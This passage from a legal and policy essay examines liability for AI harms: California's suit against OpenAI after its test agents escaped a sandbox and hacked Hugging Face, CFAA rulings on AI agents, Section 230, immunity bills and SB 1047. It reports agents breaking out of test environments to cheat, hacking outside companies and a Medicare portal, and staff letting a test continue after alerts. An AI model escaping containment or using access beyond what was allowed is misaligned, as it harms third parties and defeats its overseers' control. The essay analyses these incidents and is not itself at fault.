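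The complaint is mainly about OpenAI's conduct. Bonta wrote in his newsletter that the company "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The state praises what AI could do for science and the economy, and objects to unsafe development, not to development itself. But the model's capability is part of what made the conduct careless, since a much weaker model in the same sandbox would probably never have found the way out. California stresses that the models OpenAI is now developing are far more advanced than those on the market.

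California courts have separated a company's conduct from its product in a nuisance case before. In 2017 a state appeals court upheld a ruling against three companies over lead paint in older houses. The court based their liability on promoting the paint for indoor use while knowing the danger, not merely on making it. By analogy, OpenAI could train a model that is very good at hacking without creating a nuisance, as long as it contained the model properly.

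The wording of an injunction could still blur this distinction. If a judge ordered stronger sandboxes and constant monitoring, OpenAI would lose some money and time. If the judge stopped all work on such models until an outside expert approved the sandbox, the order could in effect pause training. OpenAI has already made a small pause of its own by stopping all training and use of the prototype on 25 July, and it said that its emergency controls slowed its research. An order that merely discouraged tests with the safeguards off would be a mistake, because OpenAI would then know less about what its models can do.

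### Two suits by nonprofits

Before California sued, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in the same court on 29 September. LASST's main request is for the court to stop OpenAI's AI agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026). It argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes such access.

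According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST also cites a California law that took effect in January, six months before the attack. The law bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company can still argue that it didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

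"Knowingly" may be the hardest part for LASST to prove. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok, and the alert in June helps its case. But that alert concerned OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI could have known that agents were misbehaving there without knowing that they were inside Hugging Face. LASST was also not the victim, and the computer crime law gives the right to sue to the owner of the damaged system. Hugging Face would have a more straightforward claim, but so far it has cooperated with OpenAI and has been admitted to a programme that gives defenders access to OpenAI's models for security work.

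On 12 November, four other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, seeking to halt advanced AI development. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) finds their evidence that AI systems get around safety controls credible, but their claims about threats to human existence speculative. The suit targets the capability of advanced models, which makes sense if no developer can contain them. But if OpenAI's carelessness was the main cause of the attack, a halt would punish the other four companies for OpenAI's mistake.

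### Who "accesses" a computer when an agent does it

Hacking laws assume that the intruder is a person. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, became the first appeals court to apply the act to an AI agent, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

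The case was between Amazon and Perplexity, another AI company, whose web browser has an Assistant that can shop for users. Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon block them. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a lower court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out.

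The Ninth Circuit lifted that order. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's conclusion that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user who sent it to Amazon was therefore the one accessing the site, and Perplexity probably had not broken the law. The judges worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. They reached the same result under California's computer crime law. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions in other ways, such as for negligence. According to FindLaw, Amazon asked the full court on 18 August to rehear the case.

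Identifying the right person is harder than this result suggests. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). A shopper who asks for a kettle might not know which pages the Assistant opens. At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key and Perplexity might be the one entering, Stockopedia reports. The court decided that the user was the one acting partly because the visits to Amazon came from the user's own computer, so a court could reach a different answer about an agent that runs on its maker's servers. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, expects that a company that helps its users enough will cross "some undefined and currently invisible line" and become the one who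 acts.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers, on OpenAI's instructions and for no customer. If an agent is only a tool, then OpenAI was presumably the one using it, so the ruling may hurt OpenAI more than it helps. But the federal act requires intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended any agent to enter Hugging Face's systems. Judge John Hinderaker asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" If the answer is no, it may be that nobody committed a crime, even though the same attack could send a human hacker to prison. Legislators could close this gap by treating an agent's acts as its operator's, or by punishing operators who are reckless.

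Bonta's choice of claims mostly avoids the problem. Public nuisance and misleading statements don't depend on showing that anyone meant to hack Hugging Face.

### Breaches by Anthropic and Meta, and the Australian Medicare portal

Some evidence supports OpenAI's claim that other companies have the same problem. METR notes in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that Anthropic has disclosed its own agents also broke out of test environments to cheat. METR has documented dozens more such cases across the major AI companies. According to SHOOTonline, Meta disclosed on 6 August that one of its models had got onto the internet during a security test and hacked another company. Meta had an outside party to share the blame with, because it attributed the incident to a "misconfiguration" in testing by Irregular, a firm it had hired.

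These cases weaken one part of California's argument, which attributes the attack to a culture at OpenAI that values growth over safety. If agents also escaped at companies with different cultures, OpenAI's culture can't be the whole explanation. More capable agents would explain why several companies had such incidents at about the same time, though other companies may have kept quiet about earlier incidents until OpenAI's disclosure made silence riskier. Culture could still explain why OpenAI's incident was so large and why its staff let the test continue after an alert.

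In one of OpenAI's earlier incidents, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The breach happened in June, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

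The delay probably explains much of the anger over a breach with such small effects. Hugging Face caught its intruders within days, but Australia depended on OpenAI to tell it. A duty to report incidents quickly would address that complaint more directly than a limit on training. Australia also has little power over how an American company runs its tests, though it can set conditions on what it sells to Australians.

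### Letters, subpoenas and bills

American state officials blamed the developer from the start. On 3 August, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird demanded answers from OpenAI. They also told it to preserve its records and warned that it might have broken state and federal law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena on 24 August. The subpoena announcement and the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) both say that OpenAI "unleashed" an experimental model. The word makes a failure to contain the agents sound almost deliberate, as Stone expects of accusers.

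The main proposals in Congress since the attack would also bind developers. The July shutdown bill and the September Senate draft target dangerous models, while Hawley and Murphy's October proposal targets harm done by agents.

The shutdown bill would probably not have stopped the attack that prompted it. The government can't order a model shut down until someone knows it is misbehaving, and OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face a week after it had ended. Hawley and Murphy's proposal fits this case better, because it would apply to OpenAI as both operator and developer and would give companies a reason to watch their tests more closely. METR has made a more modest request, that companies systematically log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the most serious ones. Such a log might have helped here, because it would have shown the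 May and June warnings to people with the authority to stop the test.

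## Section 230 and legal shields for AI developers

A legislature can settle some arguments about blame in advance by barring lawsuits against one of the parties, as Congress did for online services in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Act. OpenAI cited Section 230 in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* reports that plaintiffs suing over the Florida State University shooting expect OpenAI to cite it against them too. If the law protects a chatbot's maker as it protects a social network, many of these suits will fail regardless of the evidence about the product.

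### The main sentence and the three-part test

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a libellous message that a user had posted. The court treated Prodigy as a publisher, like a newspaper, because the service removed some offensive messages. Four years earlier another court had cleared a rival, CompuServe, treating it like a newsstand because it did not review what it carried. Prodigy received over 60,000 messages a day and could not check them all, so its safest course would have been to stop removing messages.

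Congress wrote Section 230 partly to undo the Prodigy decision. Under its main sentence, no online service or user "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Brannon and Holmes (2024), in *Section 230*, an overview written for Congress, list the three questions that courts ask:

1. Does the defendant provide or use an "interactive computer service"? Almost any online service qualifies.
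2. Does the claim treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the information?
3. Did someone else provide the information?

Section 230(c)(1) blocks a claim only if the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, the claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of information, and someone else provided that information. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as its provider, so the same information can have several providers. Section 230 does not affect federal criminal prosecutions or copyright claims, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking.

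The first appeals court to interpret the sentence read it broadly. In April 1995 someone posted fake advertisements on AOL for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing. The ads listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with them, and within days he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. Zeran sued AOL for taking too long to remove the posts and failing to screen out new ones. He argued that AOL should at least be liable once it knew about the posts, as a newsstand would be.

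The Fourth Circuit's *Zeran v. America Online, Inc.* (1997) rejected this. The judges wrote that "the original culpable party" would still be accountable, but Zeran never sued that person. He said AOL had not kept the records needed to identify the poster. The court's reading therefore protected AOL and put the blame on a malicious user whom Zeran couldn't find.

### How courts narrowed the protection

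Courts have since found several ways to avoid applying *Zeran*. Roommates.com, a site for people seeking or letting rooms, made users choose from menus to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and also made them say what they would accept in a housemate. Fair housing groups sued for discrimination, and the site replied that its users had supplied the answers. In *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that the site had helped to develop those answers by requiring them. Under the court's test, a service loses its protection if it "contributes materially" to what makes the content illegal. The site still won the case in 2012, when the same court decided that the housing laws didn't cover the choice of a housemate.

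Plaintiffs have also tried to get around Section 230 by suing over product design. Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed, and many users suspected that the app would reward them for recording 100 miles per hour. In May 2017 three young men in Wisconsin reached 123 miles per hour and died when their car hit a tree. One of them had opened the filter minutes before. The parents of two of them sued Snapchat's owner, Snap.

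In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents proceed with a suit against Snap over their sons' deaths because the claim concerned Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product, which it could have met without altering anyone's posts. The court accepted that publishing users' content could be called a but-for cause of the deaths, but said this was not enough to make Snap immune, because publishing is a but-for cause of "just about everything" Snap is involved in. The parents still could not hold Snap liable for showing their sons other people's speeding videos.

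A third group of cases concerns recommendations. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after TikTok's algorithm showed her a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves. The Third Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and nearby states, held that Section 230 protects a service from lawsuits over other people's speech but not over its own. It counted the recommendation as TikTok's own speech.

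In *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*, Goldman (2024) notes that the challenge is older than TikTok and writes that "justice is not served when the wrong entities are held liable". The Fourth Circuit took a view closer to Goldman's in 2025, when it dismissed a suit that blamed Facebook's algorithm for radicalising the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. The Third Circuit's rule seems too broad, because every social network has to choose which posts to show first, and a victim could almost always sue over that choice instead of the post.

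### The social media trials of 2026

Families and states have used the design argument against the largest platforms. Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, reports that a Los Angeles jury awarded a woman $6 million against Meta and Google's YouTube for harm from social media addiction. According to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the woman was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms. But a feed needs posts to hold attention, and its design makes those posts hold more of it. The law makes the companies answerable only for the design, and a jury can't easily separate its effect from that of the posts.

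Meta also tried to avoid other trials by appealing as soon as a federal judge in California had blocked some of the claims against it under Section 230 and let the rest go ahead. Defendants normally have to wait until a case is over to appeal, unless they have a right not to face trial at all, as some government officials do. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that Section 230 gives a company a defence against liability, not immunity from suit. Meta therefore could not appeal yet, and some 2,400 federal lawsuits continued.

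Mike Masnick's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (Techdirt, 2026) argues that the law's main benefit was to end bad cases early. He recalls the warning in the Roommates.com case that websites could face "death by ten thousand duck-bites". Cope (2026) makes a similar point in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Meta can afford a long trial, but a small forum may delete lawful posts to avoid one. That risk is real, though the criticism can make the ruling sound broader than it is. A trial judge can still dismiss a case at the start, and the ruling matters only when the judge declines to.

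An early appeal doesn't always help the company either. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2026) allowed Meta to appeal immediately under state rules, but then decided that Section 230 did not bar the state's claims.

The first trial brought by the states opened in Oakland eight days after the Ninth Circuit's ruling, and Meta settled the following week. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, about one month of its 2025 revenue, to settle claims by 47 states. It also agreed to cap the time children spend on Facebook and Instagram, stop notifications during school hours, check ages more reliably and limit "like" counts. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was due to testify, and the company could no longer delay that by appealing. Most of the remedies change the product, whose design the states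 had blamed.

### Applying the test to AI

An AI system can quote what others have written, make up something new or take an action. Section 230 probably applies differently to each.

| What the AI does | Does the claim treat the company as a publisher? | Did someone else provide the information? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes a libellous web page word for word | Yes | Yes | Protected |
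| Invents a crime and accuses a real person of it | Yes | No | Not protected |
| Breaks into another company's computers | No | Makes no difference | Not protected |

Section 230 is harder to apply to summaries. Suppose a newspaper reports that a surgeon was charged with fraud and acquitted. A chatbot summary that mentions the charge but leaves out the acquittal uses only the newspaper's facts, but the omission makes it libelous. Under the Roommates.com test, the omission should count as a material contribution.

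Protection also depends on what the user supplied. If someone types a false accusation and asks a chatbot to correct the spelling, the developer has a good claim to protection, because the user supplied everything that makes the text libellous. That claim is weaker if the user asks for "a scandal about my neighbour" and the chatbot makes up the accusation. X said that users made Grok's sexualised images, since they chose the photos and typed the requests. Roommates.com had similarly argued that its users took the last step before publication. The Ninth Circuit answered that a projectionist who starts a film is not its only producer. Users and xAI can both be providers of an image, and xAI loses its protection if it is responsible for even part of what makes the image unlawful.

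Section 230 would do little to protect OpenAI from claims over the attack on Hugging Face, because a company's duty not to break into computers has nothing to do with publishing. A claim over libellous e-mails sent by an agent would involve publishing, but the agent would usually have written the e-mails itself.

OpenAI has said that ChatGPT gave the Florida gunman factual answers that were widely available in public sources. That isn't enough for a Section 230 defence, because a website doesn't "provide" a chatbot's answer merely by containing the same fact. OpenAI could make better use of the point to dispute causation, by arguing that the gunman could have found the answers elsewhere.

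### Whether the developer is the author

The wording of Section 230 is the best argument for treating the developer as the author of a chatbot's answers. A company that trains a model to compose sentences is surely responsible, in the law's words, at least "in part" for creating them. Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote the law, agrees that it does not cover chatbots.

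Developers can argue that a model only remixes other people's writing at a user's request. Daily Journal cites law professor Eugene Volokh's reply that people also speak by rearranging words they have encountered, and can still commit libel. His reply seems right for an invented accusation, which no source contained.

Developers have a better argument that nobody at the company wrote the answer, read it or knew it was false. Prodigy also didn't know about the statements it was sued over, and AI developers have too many answers to check them all. Collin Walke, a data privacy lawyer quoted by Fortune (2025), expects courts to extend Section 230 as far as they can, partly because some courts have protected companies whose algorithms treat all content alike. But libel law already considers whether the defendant was at fault, so developers may not need immunity to win.

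OpenAI won a libel case in 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun rights group. The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI under traditional libel law, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The journalist had not believed the answer, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters could not show that he had lost anything.

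Other recent rulings have mostly gone against the companies, though only at an early stage:

- In *Bouck*, a California judge let plaintiffs argue that Meta was a "creator" of false advertisements because its AI tools had helped to generate them. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, think this could make it easier to sue companies that give advertisers such tools.
- Eslinger (2026), in *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now*, reports that another California judge dismissed a similar suit because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta helped to create the advertisements.
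- A court treated the data company LiveRamp as a provider of the dossiers it compiled about people, according to Goldman (2026), in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*. A chatbot that assembles a profile of someone from many websites does something similar.
- In July 2026 a Delaware judge considered a suit against Google by the activist Robby Starbuck, who alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into its AI. Claims Journal (2026) reports that she thought it premature to rule this out, although Starbuck says he learned of it from the chatbot. A chatbot that invents libels could just as easily have invented the confession.

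Jonathan Blavin, who defended Snap in *Lemmon*, and Andrew Nguyen also think courts are becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least when deciding whether to dismiss a case. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) summarises their view. No appeals court appears to have settled whether the law applies to generative AI.

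### The gun makers' shield

When someone uses AI to commit a crime, the law that shields gun makers may be a better comparison than Section 230. Starting in 1998, dozens of American cities and counties sued gun makers over the cost of shootings, arguing that the makers supplied dealers they knew were arming criminals. Congress responded in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most civil suits against gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their products.

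The act still lets a victim sue over a defective gun, but if someone fired it in a deliberate crime, courts must treat that crime as the "sole proximate cause" of the injury. This prevents a jury from finding that both the gunman and the maker caused the harm. In Stone's terms, the act requires courts to adopt the intentional story over the inadvertent one in such cases.

The act has other exceptions, including one for companies that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns. Families of children murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School used that exception to sue Remington over its advertising, and Remington's insurers agreed in 2022 to pay $73 million. In 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a suit by Mexico against American gun makers. Mexico said the makers knew that some dealers were supplying traffickers, but the court held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the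 makers actively helped those dealers. Under a similar law, an AI developer probably wouldn't be liable just for knowing that some of its users were criminals.

The comparison with guns has limits. A gun maker can't see what happens to a gun after selling it, whereas the developer of a closed model can still cut off a criminal. An open model is more like a gun in this respect. Gun makers' protection also exists alongside a requirement that licensed dealers check buyers' backgrounds, and AI has no similar rules on users.

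A law copied from the 2005 act would also not protect a developer whose agents acted against instructions, because there would be no human criminal to blame. The developer would therefore have a strong reason to look for one.

### Bills to grant or deny immunity

American legislators have proposed both to expose AI developers to more lawsuits and to protect them.

| Proposal | What it would do | Fate |
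|---|---|---|
| Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, 2023 | Deny Section 230 protection for content generated by AI | Senator Ted Cruz blocked it |
| RISE Act, 2025 | Protect developers from suits over errors when professionals such as doctors use their AI, if the developers publish details of their models | Not passed |
| AI LEAD Act, 2025 | Treat AI systems as products and let victims sue over defects | Not passed |
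| White House legislative framework, March 2026 | Stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models | Congress has not enacted it |
| Illinois SB 3444, 2026 | Protect frontier developers from liability for catastrophic harm, on certain conditions | Not passed |

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill might have changed little, since courts seem to be reaching the same result without it. The AI LEAD Act would matter more because it would settle whether an AI system is a product, which is still in dispute in the Raine case. The act would mainly target developers, but a deployer that substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it could also be liable.

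Like the gun makers' law, the White House proposal assumes that whoever misuses a model is to blame and the developer is not. It could undermine a state's case over the Florida shooting but not California's case over Hugging Face, where no third party committed a crime. A single federal duty of care would leave developers with a reason to prevent misuse. It would also spare them from having to follow 50 different rules on misuse, which the proposal's supporters can reasonably argue would be hard.

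Illinois's SB 3444 would have gone further in one respect, by covering harm caused by AI agents as well as by criminals. It would have applied to disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would have been protected if it had published its safety plans and reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

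Oddly, a careless developer could have been liable under SB 3444 for 99 injuries but not for 100. One argument for treating catastrophes differently is that the damages could bankrupt any company and insurers may refuse to cover them. The nuclear industry faced the same problem. Congress limited the liability of reactor operators in 1957, but it also required them to carry insurance and made public money available to victims. SB 3444 had no comparable provisions, so victims of a merely careless developer would have borne their own losses.

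### Fault-sharing in Colorado and the new European rules

Colorado's rule for discrimination in automated decisions gives neither the developer nor the deployer general immunity. If an employer's hiring software discriminates, a court will have to decide how to divide the fault between the employer and the company that built the software. This suits cases where both made mistakes, and it also gives each company a reason to keep records of the other's mistakes.

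The European Union's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, is almost the reverse of the American gun law. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's part does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. The directive gives the example of someone exploiting a security flaw in a product. If a thief used such a flaw in an AI budgeting app to empty a customer's account, a rule like the gun law would leave the customer with a claim against the thief alone. Under the directive, the customer could recover any covered loss from the app's maker, which could then pursue the thief.

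The directive also helps victims prove their case. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective or caused the damage when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers death and medically recognised psychological harm, so these rules would help a family in the Raines' position.

But the product must be defective, so a developer isn't liable merely because a criminal used its model. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, which covers injury, damage to property and loss of personal data but not purely financial losses. Hugging Face could not bring a claim under it, and the customer in the budgeting example might have trouble too if the thief took only money. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make it easier to bring claims over careless use of AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

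### How far the precedent supports immunity for AI

Section 230 shows that an early grant of immunity can last. About 40 million people used the internet when *Zeran* was decided in 1997. Almost 30 years later, the services the law protects reach billions, and its main sentence is still in force. By January 2024 Congress had amended the law only twice, and the courts did most of the narrowing. Companies had built their businesses around it by then, and people who valued online speech had joined them in defending it. An AI shield enacted now could become as hard to remove.

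A company can also win immunity after people have started blaming it. Gun makers won theirs after years of shootings and lawsuits, with the support of millions of gun owners. AI developers have many users too, but it isn't clear that those users would campaign to protect developers from lawsuits.

The reasons for Section 230 apply less well to an AI developer. Congress protected companies that carried other people's words, and a victim could at least in theory sue the person who wrote them. If a chatbot invents a libel, the user may have asked an innocent question, and nobody can sue the chatbot. Immunity for the developer would then leave the victim without anyone to sue. The same would be true if an AI agent caused harm by acting against instructions.

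Part of the reasoning behind Section 230 does apply to AI developers. Congress worried that other services would be discouraged from removing offensive posts because Prodigy's attempt to do so had made it liable for the ones it missed. Similarly, an AI developer that tests its models carefully may create evidence that later proves it knew of a danger, and Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a developer heavily for ignoring its own tests. A narrow law could stop plaintiffs from using the mere existence of a safety test as proof of fault, while still letting them sue a company that found a serious danger and released the model anyway.

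## California's SB 1047 and the choice between regulating models and uses

Immunity laws protect developers from blame in advance. In 2024 California's legislature did the opposite when it passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers of the largest models responsible for preventing catastrophes of a kind that had not yet happened. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The two sides fought partly over money, but they also had to explain whether they thought governments should regulate AI models or how people use them.

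### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A fine-tuned version of such a model, meaning one trained further, counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the operation thresholds every year.

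Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol that included tests, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training and of every copy it controlled. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". That meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also meant harm on that scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill therefore covered both misuse and agents acting against instructions.

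The bill would have barred developers from using or releasing a model if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the attorney general. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

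The bill would have let the attorney general sue violators for damages. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the court could also have imposed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and then $300 million. The developer's main duty was to take reasonable care, so a catastrophe would not automatically have made it liable. But the bill would have voided contract terms that shifted liability to customers, and it placed no duties on a deployer that only bought access to a model.

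### Newsom's two objections

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so, and that ignoring them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill didn't consider whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data, yet would have applied strict standards to even a large system's most basic functions.

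These objections have different remedies. If size is a poor guide to danger, legislators can look for a better one and still regulate developers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did this to some extent by setting a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for general models and 10^23, a thousandth as much, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Only the objection about high-risk environments is a reason to regulate uses instead.

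That objection fits everyday harms better than the ones in SB 1047. Hospitals and banks are high-risk environments because a mistake there can hurt a patient or a customer, but someone who wants help with a weapon can ask a chatbot that most people use for recipes and homework. Newsom's point about basic functions also overstates the burden somewhat, since a developer would have tested the model as a whole, not each use of it. He was right, though, that a finding of unreasonable risk would have kept the whole model off the market, even for harmless uses.

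Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he called for safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors". He began his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were based in the state, so their interests presumably influenced him. Fortune's *California governor Newsom veto AI safety bill* (2024) reports that Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist whose start-up had raised $230 million, opposed the bill, which she thought would harm American innovation. After the veto, Newsom recruited Li and other experts to advise him on what to do instead.

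### The case for regulating uses

People who would regulate uses point out that a model is a general tool. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain, opposed SB 1047 for this reason. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. The comparison fits most business uses of AI. It fits misuse less well, because a sufficiently capable model might help someone design the rest of the bomb, which a motor cannot do.

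They infer from this that harm arises in use. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a persuasive e-mail, which can be marketing or fraud depending on who sends it and why. That information isn't available to the model, so its developer can't solve the problem by changing the model. Anthropic's decision to vet customers for its strongest hacking model reflects the same difficulty. But some requests are dangerous in almost any context. Very few people have an innocent need for instructions that would make a virus spread more easily, and those few could identify themselves to the developer.

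Deployers also know the context in which a model is used. Newsom's argument depends on this, and the Replit case supports it. But deployers usually don't know much about the model itself. A small company that builds a tutoring app can't afford to find out whether the model behind it would help someone make nerve gas. When people use a developer's own chatbot, or run an open model at home, there is no separate deployer to regulate.

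The remaining premise is that thresholds age badly, as Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). A rough calculation supports her. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of one) in the training data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. It uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

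6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a thirtieth of SB 1047's threshold, yet the model came close to the best American models of the time on many tests. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2024 could be matched four years later by one trained with about 1.6 × 10^24.

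SB 1047's cost test would have added to the problem. The bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. As computing became cheaper, a run of that size would eventually have cost less than $100 million, and the bill would not have applied. Regulators can lower a threshold, but each reduction brings in smaller developers with less money for lawyers and audits.

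Lists of risky uses also become outdated. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law focused on uses such as hiring and policing and included no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules before the law passed because systems like ChatGPT did not fit a scheme that sorted AI by purpose.

### The case for regulating models

A single developer can supply thousands of deployers. If its model helps intruders too readily, the developer can fix the fault once, while a deployment rule has to work separately at every company that uses the model. Similar reasoning helped to bring in safety standards for car makers. But a safeguard inside the model applies to everyone, including people with good reasons to ask. For example, commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's staff analyse the attack on their company.

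Some harms also can't be undone. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote in support of SB 1047, calling it the bare minimum. A court can make a careless deployer pay for a deleted database, but no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit is too weak an incentive and precautions have to come earlier. But this argument has no obvious stopping point, since much ordinary research could contribute to some catastrophe. It depends on evidence that models add substantially to the danger, some of which SB 1047 would at least have required developers to collect. That evidence was thin in 2024 and is much stronger now for hacking, though not necessarily for biological weapons.

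Open models strengthen the case for acting early, because nobody can recall a model that people have already copied. Li argued that SB 1047 would discourage developers from publishing models that universities and start-ups rely on. The final text partly addressed her concern by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. But it still required developers to take reasonable care that modified copies would not cause critical harm. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model, so the developer of a truly dangerous one could hardly have published it and met that duty. Supporters would say the bill was meant to prevent such releases, but withholding a model that only appeared dangerous would have been a real loss.

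Testing a model can cause harm, as the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents showed, and a rule on uses would apply too late to prevent such harm. SB 1047 would have only partly addressed this problem. Its ban on using a dangerous model exempted "reasonable evaluation", but its security and shutdown duties would have applied from the start of training.

### Predicting capability from computing power

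Rules that apply before training need a way to identify which models will be dangerous. Researchers can predict quite well how a model's average error in guessing the next word will fall as its developer adds computing power, but they are much worse at predicting which tasks the model will be able to do.

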